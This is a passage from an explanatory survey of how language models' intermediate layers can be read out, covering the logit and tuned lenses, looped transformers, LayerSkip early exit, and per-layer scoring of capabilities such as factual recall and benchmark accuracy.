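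Ma and colleagues tested it on questions with one-token answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. On ARC, a set of school science questions, with the 32-layer LLaMA 7B:

- SimLens rose above chance at layer 14, and reached the full model's accuracy by layer 18.
- The logit lens began to rise only at layer 21, and stayed below SimLens until layer 28.
- A tuned lens fitted on ARC reached its best accuracy, 70.6%, at layer 29. SimLens had the same best accuracy at layer 24.

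By layer 18, then, the last position had gathered enough information from the question for the upper layers to produce the answer. The model may not have chosen an answer by then, because the readout included up to 14 further layers of processing. Nonlinear processing doesn't explain the whole difference from the logit lens, since Ma and colleagues report that a linear probe trained to pick out the answer also succeeded much earlier than the logit lens.

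Removing the start token lowered SimLens's accuracy by 10.7 percentage points on average, and by as much as 38 on medical exam questions. Ma and colleagues describe the token's role as global conditioning. In a model where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, the first position's state is the same for every question, so it can't supply any part of the answer. The start token probably keeps attention working normally, since the last position's attention to it was between 44% and 80% at most of the layers they sampled. When they replaced the last position's state with a random vector, accuracy on ARC fell to about 25%, as expected if that state held all the information about the question.

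Some of SimLens's headline gains reflect how poorly the logit lens performs. On yes-or-no questions, SimLens scored 84.9% at layer 16 of LLaMA 7B. The logit lens scored 0.0%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing yes or no, because it never ranked the correct answer first in the whole vocabulary, as the test required. For three newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, Ma and colleagues scored the readouts on the candidate answers instead, and the two methods' best-layer accuracies differed by at most about one percentage point. SimLens was still ahead at some middle layers, by 14.8 points at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B and 39.6 points at layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B.

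Ma and colleagues claim only "earlier faithful readout rather than a universal scaling law". They fine-tuned the models on the tasks, which could change the layers at which answers become readable. On ordinary Wikipedia text, SimLens had a lower loss than the tuned lens at every layer, but the comparison favours SimLens because they had fitted the tuned lens on ARC.

### Early guesses and later revisions

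Gathering context takes many layers, and early readouts tend to show common tokens. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, most of the tuned lens's top predictions are among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Gupta and colleagues found that later layers changed about 80% of these common-token predictions and nearly all of the early predictions of rarer tokens. They call this pattern "guess-then-refine" and explain that a common token is the best guess when the model has gathered little context.

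A readout that extracts little information from the hidden state does best by predicting common tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's constant accounts for almost all of its improvement in early layers. That constant could produce common tokens even if the model itself isn't predicting them.

Gupta and colleagues checked for such a bias by cutting the weight of "the" in the loss by a factor of 1,000 and refitting the lens. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers, which is some evidence that the preference comes from the states themselves, though the test covered only one word. The revision rate also supports this. Ten tokens that make up a third of final predictions average about 3% each, so a readout that always gave the same one would usually differ from the final prediction far more than 80% of the time. The first layer's predictions therefore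 seem to depend on the text, though perhaps only on the current token.

They also report that determiners such as "the" first reach the top rank around layer 5 in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives do so around layer 20. They interpret this as evidence that easier predictions need fewer layers. But a readout that defaults to "the" will get determiners right in early layers whether or not the model has done anything to predict them, so word frequency could explain part of the difference.

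One of their experiments doesn't rely on a lens. They took the state from which a model was about to answer a sentiment question and substituted it at the same position and layer in a multiple-choice question. When they did this at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D, but at a later layer it answered "positive" or "negative". After an early replacement, the remaining layers can evidently still fetch the right set of options from the rest of the prompt. In three of the four models, the switch came near the layer at which the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where the lens kept ranking "neutral" highly although it wasn't an option.

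### Stages of inference

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models pass through four stages, based on tests of 16 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Joins nearby tokens into words and names | Attention favours nearby tokens; deleting the first layer ruins the output |
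| Feature engineering | Builds features of meaning | Probes for word sense are most accurate near the middle |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features that are no longer useful | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become common near the end |

On this account, a middle layer can do useful computation even when its next-token score is poor. The word-sense probes, which test whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences, show this directly because they perform best at depths where the logit lens's next-token predictions are still very uncertain.

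The claim that early layers make little progress towards predicting the next token is less secure. Lad and colleagues base it on the logit lens, which is unreliable at early layers, whereas tuned-lens perplexity falls from the start. Their counts of prediction neurons have the same weakness. They classify a neuron by multiplying its output weights by the unembedding matrix, so they would miss an early neuron that promotes a token in different coordinates. Prediction may therefore appear to start at the midpoint partly because the model's coordinates come to match the output's around that depth.

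Evidence for the last stage is more direct. When Lad and colleagues ran five-layer blocks from the second half of a model twice, the final predictions became more confident, which is consistent with those layers sharpening the distribution. They note that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

### Does each layer refine a prediction?

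Falling perplexity curves suggest that a model forms a rough prediction early and improves it layer by layer. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* describes GPT-2 this way, with later layers raising the probability of a token that is already correct.

But tuned-lens curves alone can't show that layers are refining an early guess. Any network that builds useful features in sequence would produce a falling loss curve if each layer had its own fitted readout. For example, an image classifier may detect lines first, then curves, then eyes, then faces. A linear readout would predict "person" better from faces than from lines, so its loss would fall with depth even though no early layer contained a rough guess at the label.

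Reusing one readout at several layers is a better test, because it can succeed only if the layers share a format for the prediction. The logit lens does this, and it works fairly well from the middle of GPT-2 onwards. Belrose and colleagues found that the penalty for transferring a readout between layers is low for neighbouring layers and higher for distant ones, which also fits gradual refinement over short stretches. The evidence is much weaker for early layers, where the logit lens often fails.

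Belrose and colleagues' comparison of updates with gradients is stronger evidence that layers refine a prediction than a falling perplexity curve is. But only a tiny part of each update points towards lower loss. The rest could be building features for later layers, so a single update could both refine a prediction and extend a feature hierarchy.

If each layer needs the features that the previous one has just built, swapping two adjacent layers should do serious damage, whereas small independent corrections could come in either order. Lad and colleagues found that swapping adjacent middle layers in GPT-2 and Pythia did little harm, less than deleting one. This doesn't rule out a hierarchy in the middle layers, because a feature that takes ten layers to build might survive a swap of two of them. Csordás and colleagues' layer-skipping results for Llama 3.1 70B fit small independent corrections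 in the second half of the model, but look more like a hierarchy in the first half.

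## Models trained to predict from intermediate depths

Ordinary training applies the next-token loss only to the last layer's prediction, but developers can also apply it at intermediate depths, which turns those depths into trained exits. This can shrink the readout gap from many nats to almost nothing. Unlike fitting a readout after training, it also changes the layers themselves.

### The same layers, applied four times

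Looped transformers pass the state through the same stack of layers several times. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, trained looped models with 44 and 129 million parameters on WikiText-103. The smaller model has 8 layers in its stack, the larger has 12, and both apply their stack four times. All loops share one unembedding, which can decode the state at the end of each loop.

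The experiment varied where the loss applied and how the readout worked. Some models had a loss only after the fourth loop, others after every loop. Some readouts normalised the state before the unembedding, using the variant that only rescales (RMSNorm), and others applied the unembedding directly. The models had no normalisation between loops. These are the average perplexities on a sample of held-out text:

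| Model | Loss applied | Readout | After first loop | After fourth loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44M | End only | Normalised | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 5.04 |
| 44M | End only | Unnormalised | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ | 4.97 |
| 44M | Every loop | Normalised | 5.58 | 5.59 |
| 44M | Every loop | Unnormalised | 5.14 | 4.94 |
| 129M | End only | Normalised | 250 | 4.66 |
| 129M | End only | Unnormalised | 4.7 × 10¹² | 4.71 |
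| 129M | Every loop | Normalised | 4.98 | 4.97 |
| 129M | Every loop | Unnormalised | 4.68 | 4.55 |

The vocabulary has at most 20,000 tokens, so a perplexity of 1.1 × 10⁹ is far worse than uniform guessing, and the first-loop readout must be confidently wrong. The 129M model, trained in the same way, has a first-loop perplexity of 250. Training did not constrain the first-loop perplexity of either model, so the two differ by a factor of more than four million at that point, even though their final perplexities are similar.

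Looping evidently isn't enough to keep the state readable, even though the same layers have to process it every time. In the 129M model with a normalised readout and a loss only at the end, the loss after each loop was 5.52, 4.80, 3.18 and 1.54 nats, so about four fifths of the improvement came in the last two loops.

When the 44M model was trained with a loss at every loop, a single pass through its eight layers reached a perplexity of 5.14 with the unnormalised readout. The model trained with a loss only after the last loop, with a normalised readout, needed four passes to reach 5.04. One pass can therefore be enough computation for a good prediction. The second model's first-loop perplexity was enormous because it didn't learn to produce a readable prediction that early.

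### Why later loops may do little

With normalised readouts and a loss at every loop, perplexity was almost the same after the first loop as after the fourth, so stopping these models early made little difference to it. The later loops may barely change the prediction, which Sharma and Vu trace to the size of the state.

RMSNorm divides a vector by its size, so multiplying a state h by any positive number leaves the logits, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The gradient of the loss, ∇L(h), then has no component along h:

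⟨∇L(h), h⟩ = 0

This is approximate in practice because normalisation adds a tiny constant to the divisor. Sharma and Vu found that the share of the readout's gradient lying along the state was around 10⁻⁸ with normalised readouts and about 5 to 7% with unnormalised ones.

The size still affects what later loops can do. Write the state as s · u, where s is its size and u its direction. The layers normalise their own inputs, so when s is large the update from one loop depends almost entirely on u. Split the update into a part a that lengthens the state and a sideways part b. After the loop,

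new size ≈ s + a  
new direction ≈ u + b / s

A normalised readout depends only on the state's direction, and a sideways step of a given length turns a larger state less. A sideways step of length 1 turns a state of length 10 by about 6 degrees and a state of length 1,000 by about 0.06 degrees. The state's size at one loop therefore affects the losses at later loops indirectly, by changing how far later steps turn the state, but this effect also weakens as the state grows.

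In the models with normalised readouts and a loss at every loop, the average length of the final state was 39,207 at 44M and 56,051 at 129M. With unnormalised readouts, it was 44 and 77, respectively. A minority of very large states raised the averages. For example, in one 44M run the mean was 63,347 and the median was 2,986.

Penalising size in the training loss reduced the average lengths to 17 and 22 while keeping the normalised readout. Later loops then lowered perplexity, from 5.22 at the first loop to 5.00 at the fourth in the 44M model, and from 4.67 to 4.53 in the 129M model. This is good evidence that size was responsible for the flat curves, though the three additional loops improved perplexity by only 3 to 4%.

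In a second, less informative test, Sharma and Vu rescaled each state to its first-loop size before decoding it and before passing it on. The loss of the models with normalised readouts rose by less than 0.001 nats, so the growth in size after the first loop barely helped prediction. But the rescaled states were still 40% (44M) and 55% (129M) of their usual final size, and the layers had learned to work with large states, so the test can't show what the loops would do if states stayed small throughout training.

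Curves can be flat for other reasons. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance that applies a 24-layer stack four times and normalises the state after each pass, which prevents the state's size from building up. When Sharma and Vu trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model of this kind, its perplexity fell only from 888 to 884 after the first loop. However, they trained it on just 1.3 billion tokens, and the published Ouro model's perplexity levelled off only at the third loop.

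*LoopCD* (2026) improves reasoning in looped models by contrasting an early loop's prediction with the final one. Using a loop about 15 to 30% of the way through often worked well, which suggests that the later loops in those models change the prediction usefully.

### What intermediate losses cost

Sharma and Vu also scored the fourth loop on the full validation set to measure how much trained exits hurt performance. The perplexities from this separate evaluation can be compared with one another but not with those above.

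| Readout | 44M, end only | 44M, every loop | 129M, end only | 129M, every loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised | 5.40 | 6.04 | 4.88 | 5.35 |
| Normalised, size penalty | 5.28 | 5.44 | 4.81 | 4.91 |
| Unnormalised | 5.30 | 5.38 | 4.92 | 4.92 |

With normalised readouts, training with a loss at every loop raised final perplexity by 12% at 44M and 10% at 129M. The increases were 3% and 2% with the size penalty, and 1.5% and zero with unnormalised readouts. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from uncontrolled size rather than from training every loop to predict.

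*Hidden Decoding at Scale* (2026), from WeChat's AI team, found it better not to give intermediate states their own loss. Hidden Decoding replaces each token with several copies, called streams, each with its own embedding. The model processes the streams as neighbouring positions in a longer sequence. Only the last stream of each token is trained to predict the next token, and the others contribute through attention.

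In a test with two streams on a 6-billion-parameter model, the final loss was 1.874 with supervision on the last stream only and 1.880 with supervision on both. Without extra streams it was 1.908. The 0.006-nat difference between supervising one stream and both changes perplexity by only 0.6%, which variation between training runs could plausibly explain. The difference was much larger on the ARC-Challenge science questions, where the model scored 74.3% with supervision on the last stream, 65.8% with supervision on both, and 68.7% without extra streams.

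Every stream passes through all the layers, so streams are not equivalent to depths. The result is still some evidence that an intermediate state can help the final prediction more when it isn't required to produce a prediction of its own.

The WeChat team also applied the output head to the unsupervised streams in an eight-stream version of Qwen3 8B. The top token from each of these streams differed from the last stream's at most about 63% of the time, so these states were far more readable than the first loop of Sharma and Vu's 44M model trained only at the end. This is probably because the streams began as copies of a model that already predicted the next token at every position, while the looped model learned from scratch.

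Including intermediate states in the training objective doesn't guarantee that each state predicts well on its own. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) compares training with a loss at each iteration to training with a single loss on a weighted mixture of the iterations' states. In the model trained on mixtures, decoding only the last iteration's state increased the loss by about 0.2 bits per byte, even after all the iterations had run. At four bytes per token, that would raise perplexity by about 74%. The model trained with a loss at each iteration did not have this problem.

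### LayerSkip

Developers train models to predict from intermediate layers mostly to save computation. In early exit, the model stops processing a token once an intermediate prediction passes some test. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026), for example, uses a test that the prediction passes when its entropy falls below a threshold. It allows exits at any layer of an ordinary model but only between passes of a looped one.

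Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, trained Meta's Llama models to support early exit. In a coding example with the original Llama 7B, a token needed 23.45 of the 32 layers on average, so even a perfect stopping rule would have saved only about a quarter of the computation.

Their recipe skips layers at random during training, and skips later ones more often so that the model learns to rely less on them. It also adds a next-token loss at intermediate layers, using the model's own unembedding and giving later layers more weight. Applying this loss to every layer at every step slowed training and lowered the last layer's accuracy, so they applied it to only some of the layers at each step.

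Continuing the training of existing models in this way greatly improved their middle layers. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Middle layer, original | Middle layer, LayerSkip | Last layer, original | Last layer, LayerSkip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1,900 | 8.12 | 4.32 | 4.30 |
| Llama 2 13B | 507 | 10.5 | 3.97 | 3.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 110,000 | 12.2 | 5.63 | 5.38 |
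| Llama 3.2 1B | 218,000 | 22.1 | 8.52 | 8.38 |

The readout gap at the middle layer shrank from 6.1 to 0.6 nats in Llama 2 7B and from 9.9 to 0.8 nats in Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the original middle-layer readouts of the two Llama 3 models were roughly as bad as uniform guessing or worse.

Last-layer perplexity stayed about the same or improved, but other scores fell. Llama 3 8B dropped from 66.5% to 60.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 54.2% to 45.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Training the exits may not be the only cause, because the comparison is with the original model rather than one given the same amount of further training without exits.

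Elhoushi and colleagues also trained 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on different amounts of data. More training lowered perplexity at the last layer. At the middle layer, more training raised perplexity sharply unless the model had an exit loss, though random layer-skipping reduced the rise. They suggest that longer training explains why Llama 3's middle layers score so much worse than Llama 2's.

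More training probably moves the middle layers' states away from the coordinates that the unembedding uses, rather than leaving those layers with less information about the next token. If so, a better model can have a much larger gap under the logit lens without doing more of its computation in later layers.

### From trained exits to ordinary models

A trained exit shows what a given number of layers can learn to do. LayerSkip reaches a perplexity of 8.12 after 16 layers, so the original model's 1,900 doesn't reflect a limit on what 16 layers of that size can compute. But this doesn't show that the original model had already computed its prediction by layer 16. The exit loss changes the weights of all the layers below the exit, and the training method is meant to make those layers do more of the computation. An answer that becomes readable at layer 12 of a LayerSkip model may become readable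 much later in the original, or be computed differently there.

A poor score at a trained exit doesn't prove that a task needs more depth either. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the LayerSkip version of Llama 2 7B scored 4.1% at the middle layer and 23.2% at the last. Recalling facts may take more than 16 layers, or training may have done little to move recall earlier, because the exit loss averages over all tokens and few of them depend on a rare fact.

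Studying an ordinary model requires leaving its layers unchanged. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how many layers such models could skip if an oracle chose each exit by comparing the intermediate logits with the final ones. When they allowed MMLU accuracy to fall by up to five percentage points, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.7% of its layers, but Llama 3 8B could skip only 0.2% and Qwen3 8B only 0.1%. They conclude that newer models have fewer redundant layers.

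However, they used each model's own output head at every layer, so a change of coordinates could produce the same decline. They also report that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, are less suited to early exit than dense models. Yet GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model, could skip 7.3%, the most of the six models in this test.

The choice of readout makes a large difference in frozen models. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) counts an early token as acceptable if it is in the smallest set of tokens that holds 90% of the full model's probability. At half depth in Qwen2.5 0.5B, the model's own unembedding produced an acceptable token at most 1.4% of the time, while a fitted affine readout did so 61 to 78% of the time, depending on the type of text. Fitted readouts at half depth also reached 60% in Qwen2.5 7B and 69% in Llama 3.1 8B. This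 standard is looser than Wei and colleagues', but the results suggest that part of the decline they measured comes from the readout.

### Confident mistakes

Early exit usually relies on the readout's confidence, which can be misleading in early layers. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) reports that at the fourth of BERT-large's 24 layers, the readout assigned a probability above 0.7 to the wrong answer on about 12% of examples in a task with two possible answers.

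Training a model for early exit doesn't necessarily make its early layers' confidence reliable. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, compared two ordinary Llama models with two LayerSkip versions on eight classification tasks. In all four models, early layers were often overconfident in wrong answers. This improved only from about layer 16 of 32, so they allowed exits only in the second half of the layers. When the prompt contained wrongly labelled examples, however, accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer and then fell.

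Mistakes also accumulate when a model generates text from an early exit, because each bad token becomes part of the context for the next one. This does not happen when measuring layerwise perplexity. Kaplan had a 24-layer model produce every token from a fitted readout at layer 12. The text typically stayed coherent for about eight tokens, and its perplexity was 178, compared with 1.70 for the unmodified model. Refitting the readout on the model's own degraded text lowered the perplexity to 16, but the text still became incoherent after about nine tokens.

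Letting the model exit only when the readout is confident prevents most of this breakdown, but it can still lead to wrong answers. Kaplan gave Qwen2.5 7B sixty arithmetic word problems, all of which the full model solved. When the model exited at half depth whenever the readout's confidence was above 0.7, it solved only 12. Yet 87% of the tokens it produced by exiting early on this kind of text were acceptable, the highest rate among the seven kinds tested. A typical response had about 200 tokens, of which perhaps five contained the answer, so errors in those five hardly affected the acceptance rate.

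When a token exits early, the later layers don't compute their usual states for it, and Kaplan's system fills these in with approximations. Some of the errors may come from those approximations, or from earlier mistakes in the generated text, so the lost answers don't prove that the arithmetic happens in the second half of the network.

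## Scoring one capability layer by layer

A model's ability to do one thing, such as arithmetic, affects only a small share of the tokens in ordinary text, so average perplexity barely registers it. In Kaplan's word problems, about five tokens in a 200-token response contained the answer. If a capability matters for a share s of tokens, and a layer lowers the loss on those tokens by g nats, then

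change in mean loss = s · g

A gain of 2 nats on 1% of tokens lowers the mean loss by 0.02 nats. This multiplies perplexity by e^(−0.02), a drop of about 2%, for example from 12.0 to 11.8. On the relevant tokens alone, perplexity falls by a factor of 7.4. If the readout also became worse by 0.0202 nats on the other 99% of tokens, the mean loss wouldn't change.

Such a small change is also hard to detect. Suppose the change in loss from one layer to the next has a standard deviation of 3 nats across tokens, and treat the tokens as independent. A mean change of 0.02 nats then reaches two standard errors only after (2 · 3 / 0.02)² = 90,000 tokens. If the relevant tokens are scored separately, their mean change of 2 nats reaches the same threshold after (2 · 3 / 2)² = 9 of them. At one relevant token per hundred, that takes about 900 tokens of text. Even a clear drop of 0.02 nats in the average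 could come from better prediction of punctuation.

### Confidence and correctness

Perplexity depends on both which answer a readout ranks first and how confident it is. Dividing every logit by the same positive number, the temperature, changes the probabilities but not their order. For example, a readout that chooses between two answers and always puts its choice 4 logits ahead gives that choice a probability of about 98%, even if it is right only nine times out of ten.

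| Temperature | Lead after division | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 4.95 | 90% |
| 1 | 4 | 1.52 | 90% |
| 1.82 | 2.2 | 1.38 | 90% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1.69 | 90% |

A readout that is right 90% of the time has the lowest perplexity when it gives its choice a probability of 90%. Under the logit lens, early layers are unlikely to be this well calibrated, because their predictions can be as confident as those of later layers but are right less often.

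Fitting one temperature per layer on separate text removes much of this effect. A tuned lens can soften a prediction only indirectly, for instance by lengthening the state in directions that have little effect on the logits, because the normalisation after its map cancels any change of scale.

### Five narrower scores

Whether a layer "has the answer" can depend on which metric one reports. Suppose that after "The capital of France is", a middle layer's readout gives "the" a probability of 0.40, "a" 0.20, "Paris" 0.05, "Rome" 0.01 and "London" 0.008. The loss on "Paris" is 3.0 nats, and the word ranks third. The readout's top token is "the", while the full model's is "Paris". But among the three capitals, "Paris" ranks first, with 74% of their combined probability.

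| Score | Useful because | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the tokens that need the capability | It uses the whole probability | A correct preference held with the wrong confidence |
| Accuracy among candidate answers | It ignores words that aren't answers | Whether the model would give any of the candidates |
| Rank of the correct token | It shows progress before the answer comes first | Synonyms, other spellings, and how close the contest is |
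| Agreement with the final answer | It needs no answer key | Whether the answer is right |
| Accuracy of a trained classifier | It can read a state in any coordinates | Whether the model uses what the classifier finds |

The first score requires a rule for choosing the tokens, and researchers have to set it before they see the results. If they pick the tokens on which the last layer did much better than the middle one, the capability will seem to appear late, regardless of where in the model it develops.

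A constant preference for one candidate can distort accuracy among candidates. *Surrogate Fidelity* tracked the logit-lens scores of "true" and "false" in five open models on 500 questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Before the first layer, every model already substantially favoured one of the two words. This preference was the same for every question because the state there is only the embedding of a formatting token that precedes the reply. A readout with this bias gives every question the same answer, so its accuracy is the share of questions for which that answer is correct. Subtracting the average preference at each layer avoids the problem, as does measuring how well the scores separate questions whose answer is "true" from those whose answer is "false".

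The same word can also correspond to several tokens, so the rank of a single variant would understate how strongly a layer favours the word. For its main results, *Surrogate Fidelity* adds up nine variants of each label, covering three capitalisations, each with no prefix, a leading space or a leading underscore.

Answers that span several tokens are harder to score. When a readout predicts "Aires" in the usual measurement, the model has already seen the correct "Buenos", so the second part is easy. If the two losses are 4.0 and 0.1 nats, the average is a moderate 2 nats or so, but the sum is 4.1 nats, which means the readout gives the full name a probability of only 1.7%. Scoring only the first token can leave the answer ambiguous, since "San" could begin San José or San Salvador. If a tokeniser splits characters into bytes, the first token may not distinguish any answers. In UTF-8, all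 the Devanagari characters used to write Hindi start with the same byte.

A trained classifier doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary, but it works only for the answers in its training set and can pick up clues from the question's wording. For example, a Japanese-sounding name hints at its owner's citizenship. The classifier therefore needs a baseline that uses only the question's text.

### Benchmark accuracy during training

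In *Triple Phase Transitions*, Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025) scored every layer of three models on multiple-choice benchmarks at many points in training. Each model has 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters. For OLMo-2, they used 28 checkpoints ranging from 1 billion to 3.9 trillion training tokens. Each prompt contained five worked examples and a new question, and they took the logit lens's top token as the layer's answer.

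The full models' accuracy rose sharply after roughly 1 to 10 billion tokens, stagnated until about 300 billion, and then rose sharply again. In the layerwise scores, these changes appeared only in the upper layers: 22 to 32 of OLMo-2, 28 to 32 of the older OLMo-0724, and 20 to 32 of LLM-jp, a Japanese-English model.

This score rises both when a layer starts ranking an answer letter first and when it starts to favor the right one. A readout that picked one of the four letters at random would score 25%, up from almost nothing, without any knowledge of the subject. Nakagi and colleagues interpret the first surge as the models beginning to follow the task's instructions. Measuring accuracy among the four letters alone would help to check this, because it should stay near 25% until a layer starts to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

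They also fitted linear models that predict each feedforward neuron's activation from the correct answer. By this measure, the change between the second and third periods began at layer 19 of OLMo-2 and LLM-jp and layer 25 of OLMo-0724, one to three layers earlier than the changes in logit-lens accuracy. The depth at which a benchmark "appears" therefore depends on the method, even within one experiment. Training may also shift this depth by changing the coordinates a layer uses to represent information. Elhoushi and colleagues found that longer training could make a middle layer much less readable through the unembedding, so the layer might learn a good deal while its logit-lens accuracy stays flat.

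The three periods appeared only in languages that a model had learned well, which were English for the two OLMo models and both English and Japanese for LLM-jp. A flat curve for OLMo-2 on Japanese questions is therefore poor evidence about what its layers can do with the same questions in English.

### A jump within one layer

*The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) scored factual recall without using the output vocabulary. The test has 2,256 facts from Wikidata with 62 possible answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. Many different questions therefore share an answer. For example, "Argentina" can answer a question about a person's citizenship, a town's location or a film's origin.

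Rana recorded the residual stream at the last position of each prompt, after every layer. For each answer a, the centroid is the average state over the questions to which the model gave that answer:

c(a) = average of h(q) over training questions q that the model answered with a

A test question counts as readable if its state is closer to the centroid of the model's own answer than to any other centroid of the same kind. The training and test questions each use a different half of the people, towns and other subjects, so a reworded version of a test question can't end up in the training set. Before measuring distances, Rana keeps the 128 directions in which the states vary most and rescales them to equal variance. Otherwise a few very large dimensions would determine every comparison.

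In Llama 3.1 8B, readability went from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. Readability also jumped within a single layer in the other three models, though at different depths.

| Model | Layer of the jump | Relative depth | Layer before | At the jump | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 of 32 | 47% | 32% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20 of 28 | 71% | 28% | 67% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 of 42 | 62% | 35% | 83% | 92% |
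| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 of 16 | 62% | 35% | 74% | 86% |

Two controls measured how much readability the method could produce without information from the state. Pairing each question with another question's answer gave 6 to 8%, and replacing the state with counts of the letter sequences in the question gave 11 to 18%. Readability was above both controls even before the jump, perhaps because the models already associated some names with a country before retrieving the specific fact.

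Further tests on Llama 3.1 8B changed how the centroids were built or what the states contained, and measured readability at 90% of the network's depth:

- With centroids from only one type of question, such as citizenship, readability on other types was 91%, compared with 94% normally.
- With centroids from plain questions only, readability on reworded ones was 94%. One rewording was a casual message beginning "Hi, I'd appreciate knowing".
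- Removing the unembedding directions of every token in all 62 answer names left readability at 94%.

The last result is good evidence that the centroids contain more than the output direction of the answer's name. They could still represent a plan to say that name, though. As Rana points out, the middle layers might store such a plan in different directions from the ones the unembedding reads.

Readability measures agreement with the model's own answer, and Llama 3.1 8B answered only 63% of the plain test questions correctly. When Rana grouped the training questions by their true answers instead, the nearest centroid identified the true answer 75% of the time. A curve that reaches 94% therefore shows when the model's answers become readable, including many wrong ones.

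The nearest-centroid rule may also make the change look more sudden than it is, since a tiny movement can make a different centroid the nearest. Rana therefore compared the distance between centroids with the scatter of questions around them, using the original states. This ratio rose 16- to 25-fold over the network. The two steps into and out of the jump layer accounted for 16 to 32% of the rise on a logarithmic scale, compared with 5 to 13% if every layer had contributed equally. The ratio then kept rising for about ten more layers, so the states do change at that depth but don't finish converging there.

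The size of the jump also varies by kind of fact. It was 41 to 52 percentage points for countries, cities and languages but only 7 to 19 for sports. There are at most ten sports, all from one type of question, so the difference may be due to the smaller set, the kind of word, or both.

Rank distinguishes between wrong answers, which accuracy treats as the same. Rana calls a wrong answer a near miss if the model picks the right option when the question is posed as multiple choice, in at least three of four orderings of the options. In Llama 3.1 8B, 60% of wrong answers were near misses. Across the models, the right answer's centroid had a median rank of 1 or 2 at the jump layer for near misses, and 4 to 8 for other wrong answers. This rank separated the two groups with a score of 0.75 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's confidence in its reply separated them less well,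 at 0.49 to 0.66. Ranking the candidates by the model's final output probabilities worked about as well as the centroid rank, so the information was still present at the last layer.

### When a middle layer does better than the last

On some tasks an earlier layer gives better answers than the full model. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied prompts whose worked examples have wrong labels. According to Rana's summary, they found that such examples can override a correct internal answer at a critical layer. A readout from before that layer can be more accurate than the model's output. Wynn and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their Llama models, where accuracy with wrongly labelled examples peaked at an intermediate layer.

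The earlier layers may be less affected by the wrong examples mainly because attention has not yet brought in the information from them. Whether the later layers make the prediction worse also depends on how it is scored. If a prompt labels every positive review "negative", the text that follows is likely to do the same. A layer that raises the probability of the wrong label from 0.3 to 0.8 lowers the loss on that continuation from 1.2 to 0.2 nats, even as its accuracy on the real task falls.

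Middle layers have a more general advantage in text embedding. An embedding represents a whole text as one vector, which other programs use to classify, group or rank texts. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the output of every layer as an embedding on 32 such tasks in *Layer by Layer*. Some intermediate layer beat the last one in nearly every task. The absolute improvement averaged between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

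Choosing the best of many layers after seeing their scores biases the comparison in favour of intermediate layers. If 23 layers were equally good and their scores had independent random errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score would be about two points above the average. That could explain the smallest improvements but not one of 16 points. Neighbouring layers probably have similar errors, which would make the effect smaller than two points.

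Skean and colleagues suggest that autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict the next item in a sequence, makes models compress information in their middle layers. Their vision results fit this. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers of a model that predicts image patches in sequence, but rose through to the last layers in four models that don't. Their language results fit less well, because the researchers report a middle-layer advantage in every language architecture they tested, including BERT, which isn't autoregressive.

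These layers can do well on embedding tasks despite their poor next-token perplexity. Embedding tasks never use the unembedding, so they don't depend on whether a state is in the output's coordinates. If a layer rotated all its states in the same way, its logit-lens perplexity could become enormous, but the distances and angles between the states would stay the same. Embedding tasks also reward different information from next-token prediction. A good embedding of a film review captures what the review is about and whether it is favourable, while the last layer's state needs to predict the next token, which may be a common word such as "the".

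One score that does use next-token probabilities measures how well each layer predicts human reading. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, computed the surprisal of each word at every layer of 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters. They then measured how much adding this surprisal improved a regression that already used the word's length, its frequency and the words just before it to predict people's responses to the word. The table gives the improvement in log-likelihood, on the paper's scale, for layers in each fifth of the network.

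| Measure | Readout | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze duration, Dundee corpus | Logit lens | 16.5 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| Self-paced reading, Natural Stories | Logit lens | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Maze task, Natural Stories | Logit lens | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |
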